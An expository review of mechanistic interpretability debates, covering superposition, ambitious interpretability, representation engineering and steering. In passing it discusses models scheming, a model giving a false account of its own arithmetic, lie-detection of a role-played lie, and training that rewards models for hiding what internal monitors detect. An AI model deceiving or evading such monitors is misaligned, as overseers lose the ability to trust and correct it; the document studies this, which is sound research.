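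The pentagon's orientation in this example is arbitrary. No nonlinear function acts on the toy model's hidden numbers, so one could rotate the pentagon without changing any output. To study real neurons, the researchers added a ReLU to the hidden layer and trained networks with ten features and five neurons. When features were active at least half the time, each neuron represented one feature. When they were active 4% of the time or less, each feature corresponded to a pair of neurons. Five neurons make ten different pairs, so if no two features share a pair, each neuron responds to four features.

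The toy model also suggests which concepts will share a neuron. When two features never occurred together, the network tended to place them in opposite directions, where they interfere most. It placed features that always occurred together at right angles if it had room, and side by side if it did not. On this account, Canada could share a neuron with sheet music with little interference, but not with ice hockey, which often appears in the same passages. This would help explain why the concepts in a polysemantic neuron so often seem unrelated.

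### Other ways a neuron can end up mixed

Neurons can also be polysemantic when a network has enough of them to give each concept its own, as in the 2024 work by Lecomte and colleagues. Researchers call this incidental polysemanticity, and it could arise by chance alone.

Training starts from random weights. Suppose each of 1,000 features settles on whichever of 10,000 neurons responds to it most at the start. Although there are ten neurons for every feature, about 50 of the 499,500 pairs of features will share a neuron, because each pair has a 1 in 10,000 chance of landing on the same one. If the two features in a pair rarely occur together, sharing causes few errors, so training will do little to separate them.

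The features may also be at right angles without lining up with the neurons, as in the earlier example of two features turned 45 degrees from the axes. The nonlinear function inside an MLP somewhat favors features that line up with neurons, but sparsity weakens this effect because sharing neurons mostly causes errors when both features are active. Since rotation alone can make neurons polysemantic, Shi and colleagues define superposition by the feature directions, which must overlap. A single decoder of a specified kind must also be able to recover each feature to a specified accuracy.

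Both alternatives still assume that each feature is a direction. Barez and colleagues list several counterexamples, including representations spread over multiple interacting subspaces. Suppose, for example, that a network stores the twelve months as evenly spaced points on a circle, with January at 0 degrees. A neuron that reads the horizontal coordinate will output 1 for January and 0.5 for both March and November. The neuron would seem to mix separate concepts, although the network has stored one cyclical quantity in two dimensions. Giving each month its own direction would miss their order.

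### Computing with shared neurons

The toy model only stores features and reads them back. A real layer also has to compute new features from old ones, which is harder when features share neurons.

*Toy Models of Superposition* describes small networks with 40 hidden neurons, trained to output the absolute values of 100 features that could be positive or negative. Since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), an exact solution needs two neurons per feature, so 40 neurons can handle only 20 features exactly. Each neuron served one feature when the features were dense, but when they were very sparse, every neuron was highly polysemantic and the network computed useful approximations for more features than it could have handled with separate neurons for each.

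One trick uses unequal weights. A neuron takes in the first feature, x₁, with weight 2 and the second, x₂, with weight −½, and sends its output to the two results with weights ½ and 2. If x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, the neuron outputs 2, so the first result correctly gets 1 and the second gets a false 4. If x₁ = 0 and x₂ = −1, the neuron outputs ½, so the second result correctly gets 1 and the first gets a false ¼. Almost all of the interference falls on the second result, and another neuron suppresses that result when the false 4 would appear.

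Many neurons in these networks had a large weight for one feature and smaller weights for others. Such a neuron's strongest activations came almost entirely from its main feature, while its weaker activations came from a mix of features. This resembles the invented Canada neuron, whose twenty strongest firings all concerned Canada although most of its firings did not.

Later work has cast doubt on another apparent demonstration of computation in superposition. Braun and colleagues had built a model that seemed to compute ReLU for 100 sparse inputs with only 50 neurons. In *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026) compared it with a baseline that computes 50 of the functions perfectly and ignores the rest. For inputs between −1 and 1, ignoring a function gives an average squared error of 1/6 whenever its input is active,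 so ignoring half of the functions gives an average loss of 1/12, or about 0.083. The 50-neuron model did better than that on sparse inputs.

The reason turned out to be an accident of the design. The model's fixed random embedding mixed the inputs slightly, so that training was in effect aiming at

y = ReLU(x) + Mx,

where the matrix M adds a little of the other inputs to each target. When Bhagat and colleagues set M to zero, the model no longer beat the baseline on sparse inputs. The advantage grew with M, up to a point, and it disappeared when they took a model trained with M and trained it further on clean targets. So the model was probably gaining by fitting Mx, and not by computing 100 functions with 50 neurons. They could not fully reverse-engineer the solution.

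This result removes one example of computation in superposition, but it doesn't show that such computation is impossible. Shi and colleagues review explicit constructions that do compute with shared neurons. They also report theoretical results showing that, for certain families of sparse true-or-false tasks, a fixed-depth network that can compute every task in the family needs more width than a layer that only stores the answers. Estimates of how many features a layer can store may therefore overstate how many it can use in computation.

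### Evidence from language models

Nobody has a list of the true features of a large model, so researchers can't count them and compare the total with the width, and must rely on indirect evidence.

Some of the evidence for superposition comes from where polysemantic neurons occur. In the toy model, mixing increases as features become rarer. In the image classifier InceptionV1, more neurons are polysemantic in later layers, which detect rarer things, such as floppy ears rather than edges. Neurons in the first MLP layer of transformer language models are often extremely polysemantic. *Toy Models of Superposition* suggests that this layer may be separating the uses of a token, such as "die" in English and in German, and each use is rare. These patterns fit the theory, but researchers proposed it partly to explain polysemantic neurons, so the patterns are not an independent test of it.

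Success at extracting features is also weaker evidence for superposition than it may seem. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained sparse autoencoders with up to 34 million learned features on one layer of the commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet, and many of the features were interpretable. But they assumed the superposition hypothesis from the start and chose the number of features themselves. Barez and colleagues point out that such methods can recover interpretable features even without superposition.

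Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, trained a small network to reproduce 100 features through 20 dimensions. The task only requires connecting each feature to itself, but because the features share dimensions, the network also forms unwanted connections between different features. When the researchers trained a second network from another random start, only the useful connections matched across the two networks. An earlier comparison of two one-layer language models showed a similar pattern.

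In those language models, however, the useful and unwanted weights overlapped in size, so nobody could separate them by discarding the small ones. Olah and colleagues call their note very preliminary, and its evidence about language models rests on a resemblance to the toy model.

The most quantitative evidence concerns scaling laws, which describe how a model's loss falls as the model grows. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, trained a version of the toy model in which some features were more common than others. They controlled the amount of superposition through weight decay, which normally shrinks weights during training. With weak superposition, the network stored the most common features and ignored the rest, so its loss depended on how often the ignored features occurred. If the i-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to 1/i^α, with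 α above 1, the loss falls roughly as 1/m^(α−1), where m is the network's width. For α = 1.2, doubling the width reduces the loss by only about 13%.

With strong superposition, the network stored every feature, and its errors came from interference between features. When a layer of width m holds many more feature directions than dimensions, the largest overlap between two directions cannot be much less than 1/√m. The error depends on the square of the overlap, so it falls as 1/m, and doubling the width halves it. Liu and colleagues found this rate for a wide range of feature frequencies. They also reported that four families of open language models were in strong superposition and that their losses fell roughly as 1/m.

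This agreement is good evidence that width limits what language models can represent without interference. It is weaker evidence that superposition causes the scaling law, since other theories also predict power laws and the toy model leaves out the transformer layers. The limit is clearest for tokens. A language model may have more than 50,000 tokens but at most a few thousand dimensions in its residual stream, so if it represents each token by its own direction, some of those directions must overlap. It is less clear that neurons in an MLP layer mix concepts for lack of room, because the layer usually has many more neurons than the residual stream has dimensions, and nobody has been able to count the concepts it represents.

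## The view that a complete account can be reached

If superposition makes neurons polysemantic, the network may still have an orderly underlying structure, and researchers who found its features could use them to describe it. Some researchers think such a description could eventually cover a whole model. Barez and colleagues call this programme ambitious interpretability and list it as one of six orientations in the field.

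### Three claims from 2020

Much of the programme goes back to *Zoom In*, in which Olah and colleagues made three claims about neural networks. They called the claims speculative but deliberately stated them strongly. They followed the example of the biologist Theodor Schwann, who made three claims about cells in 1839. Biologists still accept two of Schwann's claims, but the third, that cells form much as crystals do, was badly wrong.

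Olah and colleagues' first claim is that features are the basic units of neural networks and correspond to directions in activation space.

They also claim that weights connect features into circuits, which people can read as algorithms. In the image classifier InceptionV1, one neuron detects cars by responding to windows at the top of an image patch and wheels at the bottom. A larger circuit detects dogs' heads. Over three layers, the network keeps separate pathways for heads facing left and right, each inhibiting the other, and then joins them in neurons that respond to both. The researchers were somewhat surprised that training had produced this solution, since the network could have just detected eyes, fur and a snout in any arrangement.

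The third claim, universality, is that similar features and circuits form in different networks. Olah and colleagues found curve detectors in several image classifiers but called their evidence anecdotal. Two features can also be closely correlated without being the same. For example, a detector of fur texture would correlate with a detector of dogs' bodies. If universality is false, researchers can still study circuits, but they will have to start again with each important model.

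Claims about circuits are testable, because someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what happens when its weights change. They are also much narrower than claims about a whole model. Olah and colleagues expected, but did not demonstrate, that with enough effort researchers could break claims about a model's behaviour down into claims about circuits.

### Messy neurons as the wrong unit

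Polysemantic neurons get in the way of this plan. When a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, one weight stands for 25 connections between meanings, which nobody can examine separately. In 2020, Olah and colleagues hoped either to "unfold" a network into pure features or to train networks without polysemantic neurons.

People who hold this view take polysemantic neurons as a sign that neurons are the wrong unit of analysis. By analogy, two microphones in a room with two people talking will each record a mixture of both voices, but software can often separate them. The idea that a network might spread a concept over many units is much older than the current field, and Barez and colleagues trace it to work by Hinton and others in 1986.

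The car detector in InceptionV1 is the most direct evidence in *Zoom In* that a network can compute a concept separately before mixing it with others. One neuron responds to cars alone, but in the next layer the network spreads the car feature over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. The earlier neuron indicates that the network can already distinguish cars from dogs, so an inability to separate them doesn't explain the mixing. Olah and colleagues suggest that the mixing saves neurons.

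This is one circuit in an image classifier, and it doesn't show that every mixed neuron has clean features behind it. The reasoning could also become impossible to refute, because if features turn out to be messy too, someone can always say they were the wrong unit and propose another. To avoid this, proponents need to say in advance what the right units would let them do.

### What clean features would make possible

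Olah (2023), in *Interpretability Dreams*, describes superposition as the main obstacle to studying larger structures. He compares features and circuits to the axioms of mathematics, which mathematicians rarely work from directly but can use to check a doubtful claim. Researchers could similarly describe a model at a higher level and use circuits to check the description.

He thinks such a check is necessary because researchers can easily find support for a wrong hypothesis about a network. Suppose a researcher trains a probe to find a dog-head detector in an image model. The probe may succeed in a layer that has only detectors for snouts, fur and eyes, because together these predict a dog's head very well. The researcher would then report a feature that the layer doesn't have.

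A list of clean features might still be too long for anyone to understand. Olah hopes that the features will be organised, so that a model is like a database with many entries but a simple structure. Some language models seem to have neurons for a particular token in a particular language, such as "die" in German. A model with one such feature for each of 1,000 tokens in 20 languages would have 20,000 features, but a reader who knew the pattern would need only the lists of tokens and languages.

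Most of Olah's examples of larger structure come from image models. In networks designed with layers split into separate branches, similar neurons gathered in the same branch. A small experiment suggested that networks without branches have a comparable organisation in their weights. The pattern broke down in later layers, which Olah thinks is probably due to superposition. Superposition tends to put unrelated features together, which would hide any grouping of related ones.

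Olah also gives induction heads as an example of a small mechanism with a large effect. These are attention components that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and promote whatever followed it. When they form during training, they can cause a visible bump in the model's loss curve. Olah speculates that many other circuits each reduce the loss in their own way, and that a theory of how these circuits depend on each other could explain how models improve with size. He describes everything in the essay as extremely speculative.

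### Gao's case for keeping the goal

By late 2025, some researchers had moved away from the goal of fully understanding neural networks. Nanda describes the Google DeepMind team's shift in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, responded to these researchers that December in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, which he presented as his personal opinion.

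Gao's first argument concerns questions that a model's behaviour cannot easily settle. A programmer can look for an error by printing a few values, guessing at the cause and trying again, but each attempt gives only a little information. A debugger, which lets the programmer inspect the program while it runs, can reveal several false assumptions at once. Gao thinks mechanistic understanding could do the same for a question such as whether a model is scheming, that is, only pretending to share its developers' aims. How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 is a harmless example of such a question, since asking for more sums would not have shown whether the model carries the 1.

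The sum also shows a limit of this argument, because Lindsey and colleagues settled that question with a partial circuit. Debugging requires a good account of the relevant part of a model, so it would support the case for a complete account only if nobody could tell in advance which parts are relevant.

Gao's second argument is that understanding is more likely to carry over to future systems. Someone who knows why a software fix works has a better idea of which changes would break it than someone who changed settings until the software worked. But Gao expects future systems to look very different from current ones. If they do, the circuits that researchers find today may not recur, and the lasting benefit would have to come from general principles and methods.

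He also argues that researchers can measure progress without a precise definition of full understanding. One test is to predict each feature's activations from its description, replace the real activations with the predictions, and see whether the model performs as well as before. Another is causal scrubbing, which tests an explanation by swapping activations between inputs that the explanation treats as equivalent. For example, if a component tracks only whether a sentence mentions Canada, swapping its activations between two sentences that mention Canada should not make the model perform worse.

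Gao admits that every existing technique scores zero on the strongest metrics anyone can think of. Researchers therefore use weaker metrics, and on these he sees clear progress. In 2022, a circuit for one simple behaviour included more than 1,500 channels across over two dozen attention heads, and left out the MLPs. In the models his own group trains to have few connections, a circuit for a similarly complex behaviour needs only about six channels and neurons. *High level approaches to rigor in interpretability*, whose author is known as a sceptic of the field, also reports that its rigour has improved since the early work, much of which the author saw as "just-so stories".

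The zeros leave plenty of room for progress, as Gao says, but a test on which everything scores zero cannot show how close the field is to a complete account. Progress on weaker metrics is encouraging only if it eventually leads to progress on the strong ones.

Gao proposes making an interpretable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 language model with about 117 million parameters, as the next step. He thinks that better metrics and steady improvement on them could produce one, and that studying it would teach researchers a lot about how to make an interpretable GPT-2. He writes that fully understanding neural networks might not be possible, but he defends the attempt as a gamble that would be very valuable if it succeeded.

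### Amodei's forecast

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, makes a more confident prediction in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), where he writes that he would "bet strongly" on an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years. He means a scan that would be highly likely to find a wide range of problems in even very advanced models, including tendencies to deceive or seek power and weaknesses that let users bypass safeguards. Anthropic's goal is for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

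He worried that even this would be too slow, because he thought extremely capable AI systems could arrive in 2026 or 2027. He was optimistic because of recent work on features and circuits, and because of an exercise in which one team deliberately put a flaw into a model and other teams had to find it. Several teams succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. *The Story So Far* gives a gloomier account of the same period, in which researchers had lost their early clarity and were confused again by 2024–2025.

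Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion features or more. The roughly 30 million that Anthropic had extracted from Claude 3 Sonnet would then be roughly 3% of the total at most.

His forecast could come true without a complete account. Doctors find tumours on MRI scans without being able to explain everything the body does, and a scan that detects most of a model's problems could likewise leave much of the model unexplained. Even a nearly complete account might omit the one mechanism that causes a rare but serious failure.

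### Too much detail for one person

A commenter under Gao's post doubted that full understanding is a coherent goal, if it means that a particular person can answer any question about a model without handing the question to another system. The commenter argued that the world is very detailed, that AI systems inherit much of this detail, and that no person can hold it all. With Amodei's estimate of a billion features, someone who spent one minute on each label and worked 2,000 hours a year would need over 8,000 years to read them all.

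A defender might say the person needs to look up only the details relevant to each question. But the commenter argues that to be certain of even one answer, the person must also know that no hidden structure elsewhere in the model makes that answer wrong. Suppose someone has found a circuit that makes a model refuse dangerous requests. To be sure the model always refuses, they must rule out every other mechanism that could override this circuit, including any that acts only on rare inputs.

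The defender could ask for good evidence instead of certainty. The commenter used to be more hopeful about this, but points to two practical difficulties. Some attention heads, called negative heads, lower the score of the answer that other components promote. Networks also show self-repair, in which later components compensate when researchers remove an earlier one. If a component normally adds 3 units to the right answer's score, and later components restore 2 of them when it is removed, the measured effect will be only 1. The commenter also questions whether the project should be called ambitious if good evidence is enough.

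Olah's comparison with a database is the best available answer to the first part of this objection. Nobody has read every row of a large database, but people who know its structure can still understand it and look things up. Requiring one person to understand the whole network is also a strict standard. No single engineer knows every part of an airliner, but a group of engineers with good records can explain any part of it.

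The database comparison doesn't resolve the point about hidden structure, because knowing how a database is organised doesn't rule out one unusual row. Ruling one out requires searching every row. Olah suggests something similar for models. A complete set of features would give researchers a list to search, which might let them support a claim such as "the model will never lie". A computer could do the searching, so no person would need to keep all the detail in mind. But the list would have to be complete and the descriptions faithful, and Olah calls the idea vague and highly speculative.

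Another answer is to have AI systems do most of the analysis, which the commenter's definition of understanding rules out. Olah thinks this may be necessary, but he worries that humans might not be able to follow the resulting explanation, just as no human can follow the computer proof of the four colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any map. His other reservation is that if the aim is to find out whether AI systems are safe, people would first need a reason to trust the system that does the checking.

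Under the same post, another reader gave a practical answer to the commenter's last question. If developers use a signal from inside a model to improve its behaviour, they also reward the model for hiding whatever the signal detects. A deeper understanding of the model might be harder to evade, and would help developers correct the cause of a problem. This reader thinks a research programme is promising if it could produce useful results after ten years of work and a lot of AI labour, even if its current results look very limited.

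The objection shows that one person could not be certain about everything a model does, but it doesn't show that a model lacks the organisation needed for a much shorter account. The first commenter also likes most of the research Gao describes and agrees that much of it is more likely to carry over to future systems.

### What would have to be observed

An interpretable GPT-1 would be the clearest early evidence for this view, but only if the account covered the parts of the model researchers had not picked out. In Gao's sparse models, randomly chosen neurons are much harder to interpret than those in the circuits his group isolated. In a fair test, outsiders would therefore wait until the account was finished, choose neurons, inputs and changes to the weights at random, and compare the account's predictions with what the model does. Researchers should also be able to replace all the model's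 activations at once with ones predicted from the account, with little loss of performance.

The work of explaining a model would then have to get easier with each one. The largest version of GPT-2 has about 13 times as many parameters as GPT-1. If it took 13 times as much work to explain, and the work kept growing at that rate, the largest models could not be explained without a great deal of automation. If universality holds, many features and circuits from the first model should reappear in the second, and the work should grow much more slowly than the model. The length of the account would also have to grow more slowly than the model, or the account would end up little shorter than the list of weights.

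The explanations would also have to fit together. A mathematician who commented on Gao's post asked whether researchers might find a correct explanation for every small region of the data even if no explanation holds for all of it. They could then explain the model's behaviour on any input but would still have no single account of the model.

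## The view that mechanism is the wrong level of explanation

Some critics of the ambitious programme would not be surprised if explanations of small regions never combined into a single account. Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that neural networks are complex systems, which scientists rarely understand by starting from the smallest parts. They think neurons and circuits are the wrong place to start studying a model's internals. They recommend representation engineering, a method Hendrycks helped to develop for finding patterns of activity across many neurons.

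### Many weak interactions

A complex system in this sense has a huge number of components with weak nonlinear connections, and properties that a few of those components would lack. Meteorologists don't forecast the weather by tracing molecules, and few psychologists explain behaviour by measuring what each neuron contributes. Hendrycks and Hiscott follow the physicist Murray Gell-Mann's advice to work at the level where the most regularities hold.

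Nonlinearity makes a part's effect depend on what the other parts are doing. Suppose a neuron's effect on an answer is the sum of 1,000 terms, each +0.01 or −0.01 depending on the state of some other neuron. If the signs are independent, the effect averages zero over many inputs, but on any one input it is typically about +0.3 or −0.3. Researchers might find that the neuron promotes the answer in one kind of text and opposes it in another. What makes the neuron fire could be just as unstable, since that also depends on many other neurons. On this view, researchers should expect a "Canada neuron" to have false alarms and misses, and a better label would not help much.

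A whole layer can be more regular than its individual neurons. Suppose half of a set of passages concern Canada, and each of 10,000 neurons outputs 0.05 more on average for those passages, with random variation that has a standard deviation of 1. Someone guessing the topic from one neuron would be right about 51% of the time. If the random variation is independent across neurons, the sum of all 10,000 outputs would be 500 higher on average for the Canada passages, with a standard deviation of 100, and someone guessing from the sum would be right more than 99% of the time.

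In *Representation Engineering*, Zou and colleagues (2023) compare the disagreement over how to explain neural networks with a dispute in neuroscience. One school explains thought by the connections between neurons, and another by patterns of activity across populations of neurons. Zou and colleagues side with the second and think circuits are unlikely to explain a network fully, "even in principle". Part of their evidence is that image classifiers and language models often keep working when researchers remove entire layers.

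This evidence is weaker than it looks. Removing a layer leaves everything else in the residual stream, and self-repair by later layers may hide part of the loss. The fact that a network still works without a layer therefore doesn't show that the layer had no function.

### Knowing more than one can tell

Hendrycks and Hiscott also argue from tacit knowledge. A driver who picks one parking space over the next often can't say why, because too many small influences went into the choice. The philosopher Michael Polanyi described this as "we know more than we can tell". If people can't spell out their own reasons, Hendrycks and Hiscott think it is ambitious to expect a step-by-step account of a model of similar complexity. They point out that it is only an assumption that such a model reasons by steps a person could grasp.

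But the driver can't inspect his own neurons, so his silence shows only that introspection is limited. Claude 3.5 Haiku gave a false account of how it added 36 and 59. Even so, researchers found part of the mechanism by examining the network.

Hendrycks and Hiscott quote a remark from Geoffrey Hinton that is harder to answer. He said in 2018 that if simple rules could decide whether an image contains a pedestrian, programmers would have solved the problem long ago. This suggests that a faithful account of a network that detects pedestrians will be long, and they add that shortening it would lose the edge cases. Hinton's remark doesn't settle whether a long account could have orderly parts.

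### A record of exceptions

Hendrycks and Hiscott describe the returns from over a decade of interpretability work as "roughly nonexistent". They say researchers frequently claim to have found the single role of a neuron or circuit, and others then find exceptions. One of their examples is the BERT neuron whose apparent meaning changed with the text collection. Another is a circuit that took months to find in DeepMind's Chinchilla model and worked less well when the task's format changed slightly. They also cite saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that supposedly mattered most to a decision. A 2020 paper found that some of these maps barely changed when researchers set layers of the model to random values.

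Not every item on this list counts against mechanistic explanation. Saliency maps describe inputs, not internal parts, and Zou and colleagues themselves treat them as a separate approach. The record of failures is good evidence against naming neurons after the examples that activate them most strongly, but the superposition hypothesis predicts the same failures. So the exceptions can't show whether the network has no stable parts or researchers have been looking at the wrong ones. How common the exceptions are also matters, since an explanation that fails on one input in a thousand may still be a good one.

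### Honesty as a direction

In representation engineering, researchers find a direction that separates contrasting prompts, then use it to change what the model does. The survey *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025) calls these steps representation reading and representation control.

Zou and colleagues applied the method to honesty. They gave a chat model true statements, once with an instruction to be honest and once with an instruction to be dishonest. They cut each statement off after every token and recorded the activations at the last remaining token. Because the statements are the same under both instructions, subtracting one set of activations from the other should remove most of the information about the subject matter and leave what the instruction changed.

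Zou and colleagues then reversed the sign of every second difference and found the direction along which the resulting differences vary most, known as their first principal component. Without the reversal, a shift common to all the pairs would be lost, because the method normally subtracts the average. A token's honesty score is how far the model's activation at that token lies along this direction.

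This score distinguished honest from dishonest instructions in over 90% of new examples. The researchers then combined scores from 20 middle layers into a lie detector and tried it on a model playing a student who had received a D− and thrown away the teacher's gradebook. When they increased the pressure to lie, the model claimed a B+ and the detector responded more strongly. But the directions had exceptions from the start, much as neurons do. The detector also responded to the words "say that I did better" in an answer where the model admitted to the D− and only mentioned the temptation to lie. A similar detector for immorality responded to "use the gun" in harmless text.

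Zou and colleagues tested control by steering models with the honesty direction. When they subtracted it, a model that had correctly named Everest as the highest mountain answered that the highest mountain was in the United States. They also tested two Llama 2 chat models on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions.

| Method | Accuracy, 7 billion parameters | Accuracy, 13 billion parameters |
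|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 31.0% | 35.9% |
| One fixed direction | 34.1% | 42.4% |
| New difference for each input | 47.9% | 54.0% |

For the last row, the researchers ran each input with both a truthful and an untruthful instruction and used the difference between the two sets of activations. This more than tripled the computation but accounted for most of the improvement. The fixed direction added only 3.1 and 6.5 points, so the change that makes an answer more truthful seems to depend heavily on the question.

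A direction that detects a concept well also doesn't necessarily give control over it. In another experiment, the direction that best distinguished pleasant scenarios from unpleasant ones had little or no effect when the researchers added it to the activations. Zou and colleagues therefore recommend testing the effects of strengthening, removing and restoring a direction, as well as how well it predicts.

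### A pattern shared by three models

A more recent result fits Gell-Mann's advice better. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three open models play 275 characters and averaged the activations for each character. In all three models, the direction along which the characters differed most ran from figures such as bards and ghosts to roles such as evaluator and consultant. The characters' positions along this direction correlated above 0.92 between any two models. The models' default behaviour as a helpful assistant was close to one end.

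Lu and colleagues then defined an "Assistant Axis" as the average activations during ordinary behaviour minus the average during full role-play. They report that keeping activations within a normal range along this axis reduced harmful and bizarre responses without degrading the models' capabilities.

A list of neurons would not have revealed this pattern, because the three models have different neurons. But the models agreed less on other directions, and on the third most important one, Gemma had almost nothing in common with the other two. In ordinary conversations, the directions that distinguish characters together explained only 19% to 34% of the variance in activations. The method finds regularities that cover part of what a model represents, and it isn't meant to explain the rest.

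### Mechanisms in complex systems

The comparison with weather treats neurons like molecules. Molecules of the same gas are interchangeable, so averaging over them loses little that matters to a forecast, but each neuron has its own weights and connections.

Living things may be a better comparison. Biologists explain organisms by their cells, proteins and organs, which also interact nonlinearly, without starting from subatomic particles. In *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, the philosophers Kästner and Crook recommend using discovery strategies from the life sciences to uncover how AI systems are organised. They think that piecemeal explanations fail to show how a system works as a whole, and that safety requires this wider understanding.

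Hendrycks and Hiscott also argue that biology supports their view, since biologists begin with higher-level characteristics. They ask researchers to give mechanistic work fewer resources, not to stop it entirely. So part of the disagreement is about where to start. Researchers could use a regularity such as the Assistant Axis to decide which mechanism to look for, even if they could not have found that regularity by starting with neurons.

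Another reply is that AI researchers have advantages that no biologist or meteorologist has. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, propose studying neural networks "as naturalists studying a complex system", by observing them, forming conjectures and trying to refute them. But AI researchers can also see every part of a network exactly, change any part at any moment, and repeat an experiment perfectly. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare them to a physicist who could measure and move every atom at will.

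They accept much of the argument from complexity. They think networks show the pitfalls of reductionism, because researchers know every part and still don't understand the whole. They also concede that low-level explanations may never lead to higher-level ones, and that studying AI agents separately may not explain how they behave as a group, just as studying single birds may not explain a flock. A critic could say that lack of access was never the obstacle to understanding, since researchers already have perfect access.

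Ayonrinde and Jaburi still defend mechanistic explanation, because a network that performs well on new inputs must have picked up some of the structure in its training data. An explanation can aim to match that structure at each step, and researchers can check whether it does. People might still be unable to understand the explanation, because the network might rely on "alien concepts" that nobody can translate into human terms. Ayonrinde and Jaburi conjecture that such concepts are rare and say that the field depends on this, but they offer no argument for it.

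### Directions with several meanings

The most damaging reply is that a direction found from the top down can be as mixed as a neuron. In *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026) computed the average difference in activations between medical question-answering and general text. They added this direction to a model's activations while it responded to 128 ordinary instructions, and had another model name the main concept in each response. The concepts included immune signalling, mouse models and scientific studies, but also the fuel that heavy traffic consumes.

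The researchers then trained a small sparse autoencoder on individual differences. In one layer, it produced separate directions for cell signalling, medical treatment, research findings and disease, each with more consistent effects than the original direction. Part of this improvement came from filtering out poor candidates. Most of these topics belong to medicine, so the original direction may represent one broad concept rather than several unrelated ones. A clearer case is a direction meant to represent unsafe content in general, which in one layer mainly represented cyberattacks.

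Side effects are also common. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, steered three models and scored the responses for 67 behaviours. Between 33% and 50% of the tested behaviour pairs were linked, so steering one behaviour typically changed 22 to 33 others. For some pairs, the sign of the effect depended on which behaviour was steered. Steering one model towards thoroughness made it disclose more uncertainty, but steering it towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) reports that side effects generally grow with the intended effect.

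Even a direction that steers a model well may not be how the model itself represents the concept. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that many geometrically different directions produced the same behaviour in tests of five traits in two models. The paper confirms that steering works but concludes that its success can't show what a direction represents.

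The Assistant Axis has exceptions too. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, extracted it in 31 languages from one of the models Lu and colleagues used. On a scale where 1 means the same direction, similarity to the English axis ranged from 0.911 for Spanish to 0.378 for Swahili. Two separate Swahili extractions had a similarity of 0.886 to each other, so noise alone is unlikely to explain the gap. However, no person checked the translations. In all 30 other languages, the model's ordinary state fell outside the limit calibrated on English, so applying that limit would alter its activations even when nothing was wrong.

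Defenders can answer that side effects follow a pattern. Ong and colleagues found that a single trade-off, mostly between elaborate and terse responses, explained about 64% of the variation in effects. They also correctly predicted, without steering the model, whether a major side effect would strengthen or weaken a behaviour in 68% to 78% of the cases they flagged. Hendrycks and Hiscott hope for this kind of higher-level regularity, but the predictions were wrong in roughly a quarter of the flagged cases, and the safety-related behaviours varied between model families.

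A defender might also say that representation engineering only has to work well enough to monitor and control a model, while mechanistic interpretability researchers promised to explain it. The distinction is reasonable, but it weakens the argument from the field's record, because if a direction can be useful despite its exceptions, a neuron or a circuit can be too.

### What would count against this view

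The claim that single parts have no stable role would be harder to defend if exceptions became rarer as researchers found better units, and if those units kept their meaning in new kinds of text, other languages and larger models. The feature for adding a 6 and a 9 is a small example of such stability, since it played the same role in sums and in journal citations.

The claim that mechanistic work isn't worth the effort needs a different test. Researchers could choose some behaviours in advance, including rare failures, and ask one team to predict them from circuits and another from top-down directions. If the team using circuits repeatedly predicted failures that the other team missed, with similar effort, the case for starting at the higher level would be much weaker. It would also be weaker if directions became reliable only after researchers had broken them down into smaller components,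 as Hiramatsu and colleagues did with the medical direction.

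## The view that partial understanding is what can be had, and is useful

One could compare circuits and top-down directions by how well each predicts a model's failures. Nanda and the interpretability team he leads at Google DeepMind want to judge all work on model internals by practical tests of this kind. They do not favour any level of explanation, and they have stopped trying to explain a whole model. They think that partial knowledge already helps to make AI safer, and that most researchers joining the field now would do more good by using it than by trying to complete it.

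### How the DeepMind team changed its goal

Nanda entered the field when researchers were finding readable neurons in image models. He later took apart a small network trained on clock-style addition, in which 9 + 5 gives 2, and found that it had learned a neat algorithm based on trigonometric identities. He thought researchers might be able to understand everything important in a language model too, though he knew the attempt might well fail. In a 2025 interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours, he said that the attempt had been worth making but hadn't worked out very well. He now thinks interpretability has a high chance of mattering moderately, rather than a low chance of mattering enormously as he used to think.

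One of his reasons is that models do many things at once. When asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, a model looks up the fact, but it probably also has cruder rules that favour the same answer. The word "Jordan" alone might make "basketball" a little more likely, and basketball is a common answer to questions about sport. A full explanation of this one answer would have to include every such rule and its weight.

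In the team's December 2025 post, Nanda suggests that networks in general have some legible structure, which shows the main factors behind a behaviour, and a long tail of messy rules of thumb that also matter for performance. He thinks the field's successes have come from the legible structure, and that researchers have made little progress on the tail. If he is right, an account of the legible structure could be short and faithful but would be incomplete, and adding the tail would make it long.

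The post also lists more technical obstacles. Models may spread features across several layers as well as across neurons. The behaviour that matters most now often unfolds over long written reasoning, many turns of conversation and tool use, so explaining how a model picks its next token covers only a small step of it. Sparse autoencoders leave a reconstruction error that shows no sign of disappearing, and self-repair makes the results of ablations harder to interpret. Methods for training more interpretable models exist, but the team sees no sign that they will become cheap enough for the largest models.

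These reports of slow progress don't prove that a complete account is impossible. Nanda writes that the team can't rule out success with more time and investment, and he wants full reverse engineering to continue as one bet among several.

### Success on a task

The DeepMind team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and measured its progress by reconstruction error. The error fell, but Nanda writes that the team could not tell how useful the improvement was. Zero error would have been excellent, but nobody knew how much error was acceptable, or what a researcher could do at 15% error but not at 20%. If the missing 15% included whatever the model uses to represent deception, the better autoencoder would still be useless for detecting deception.

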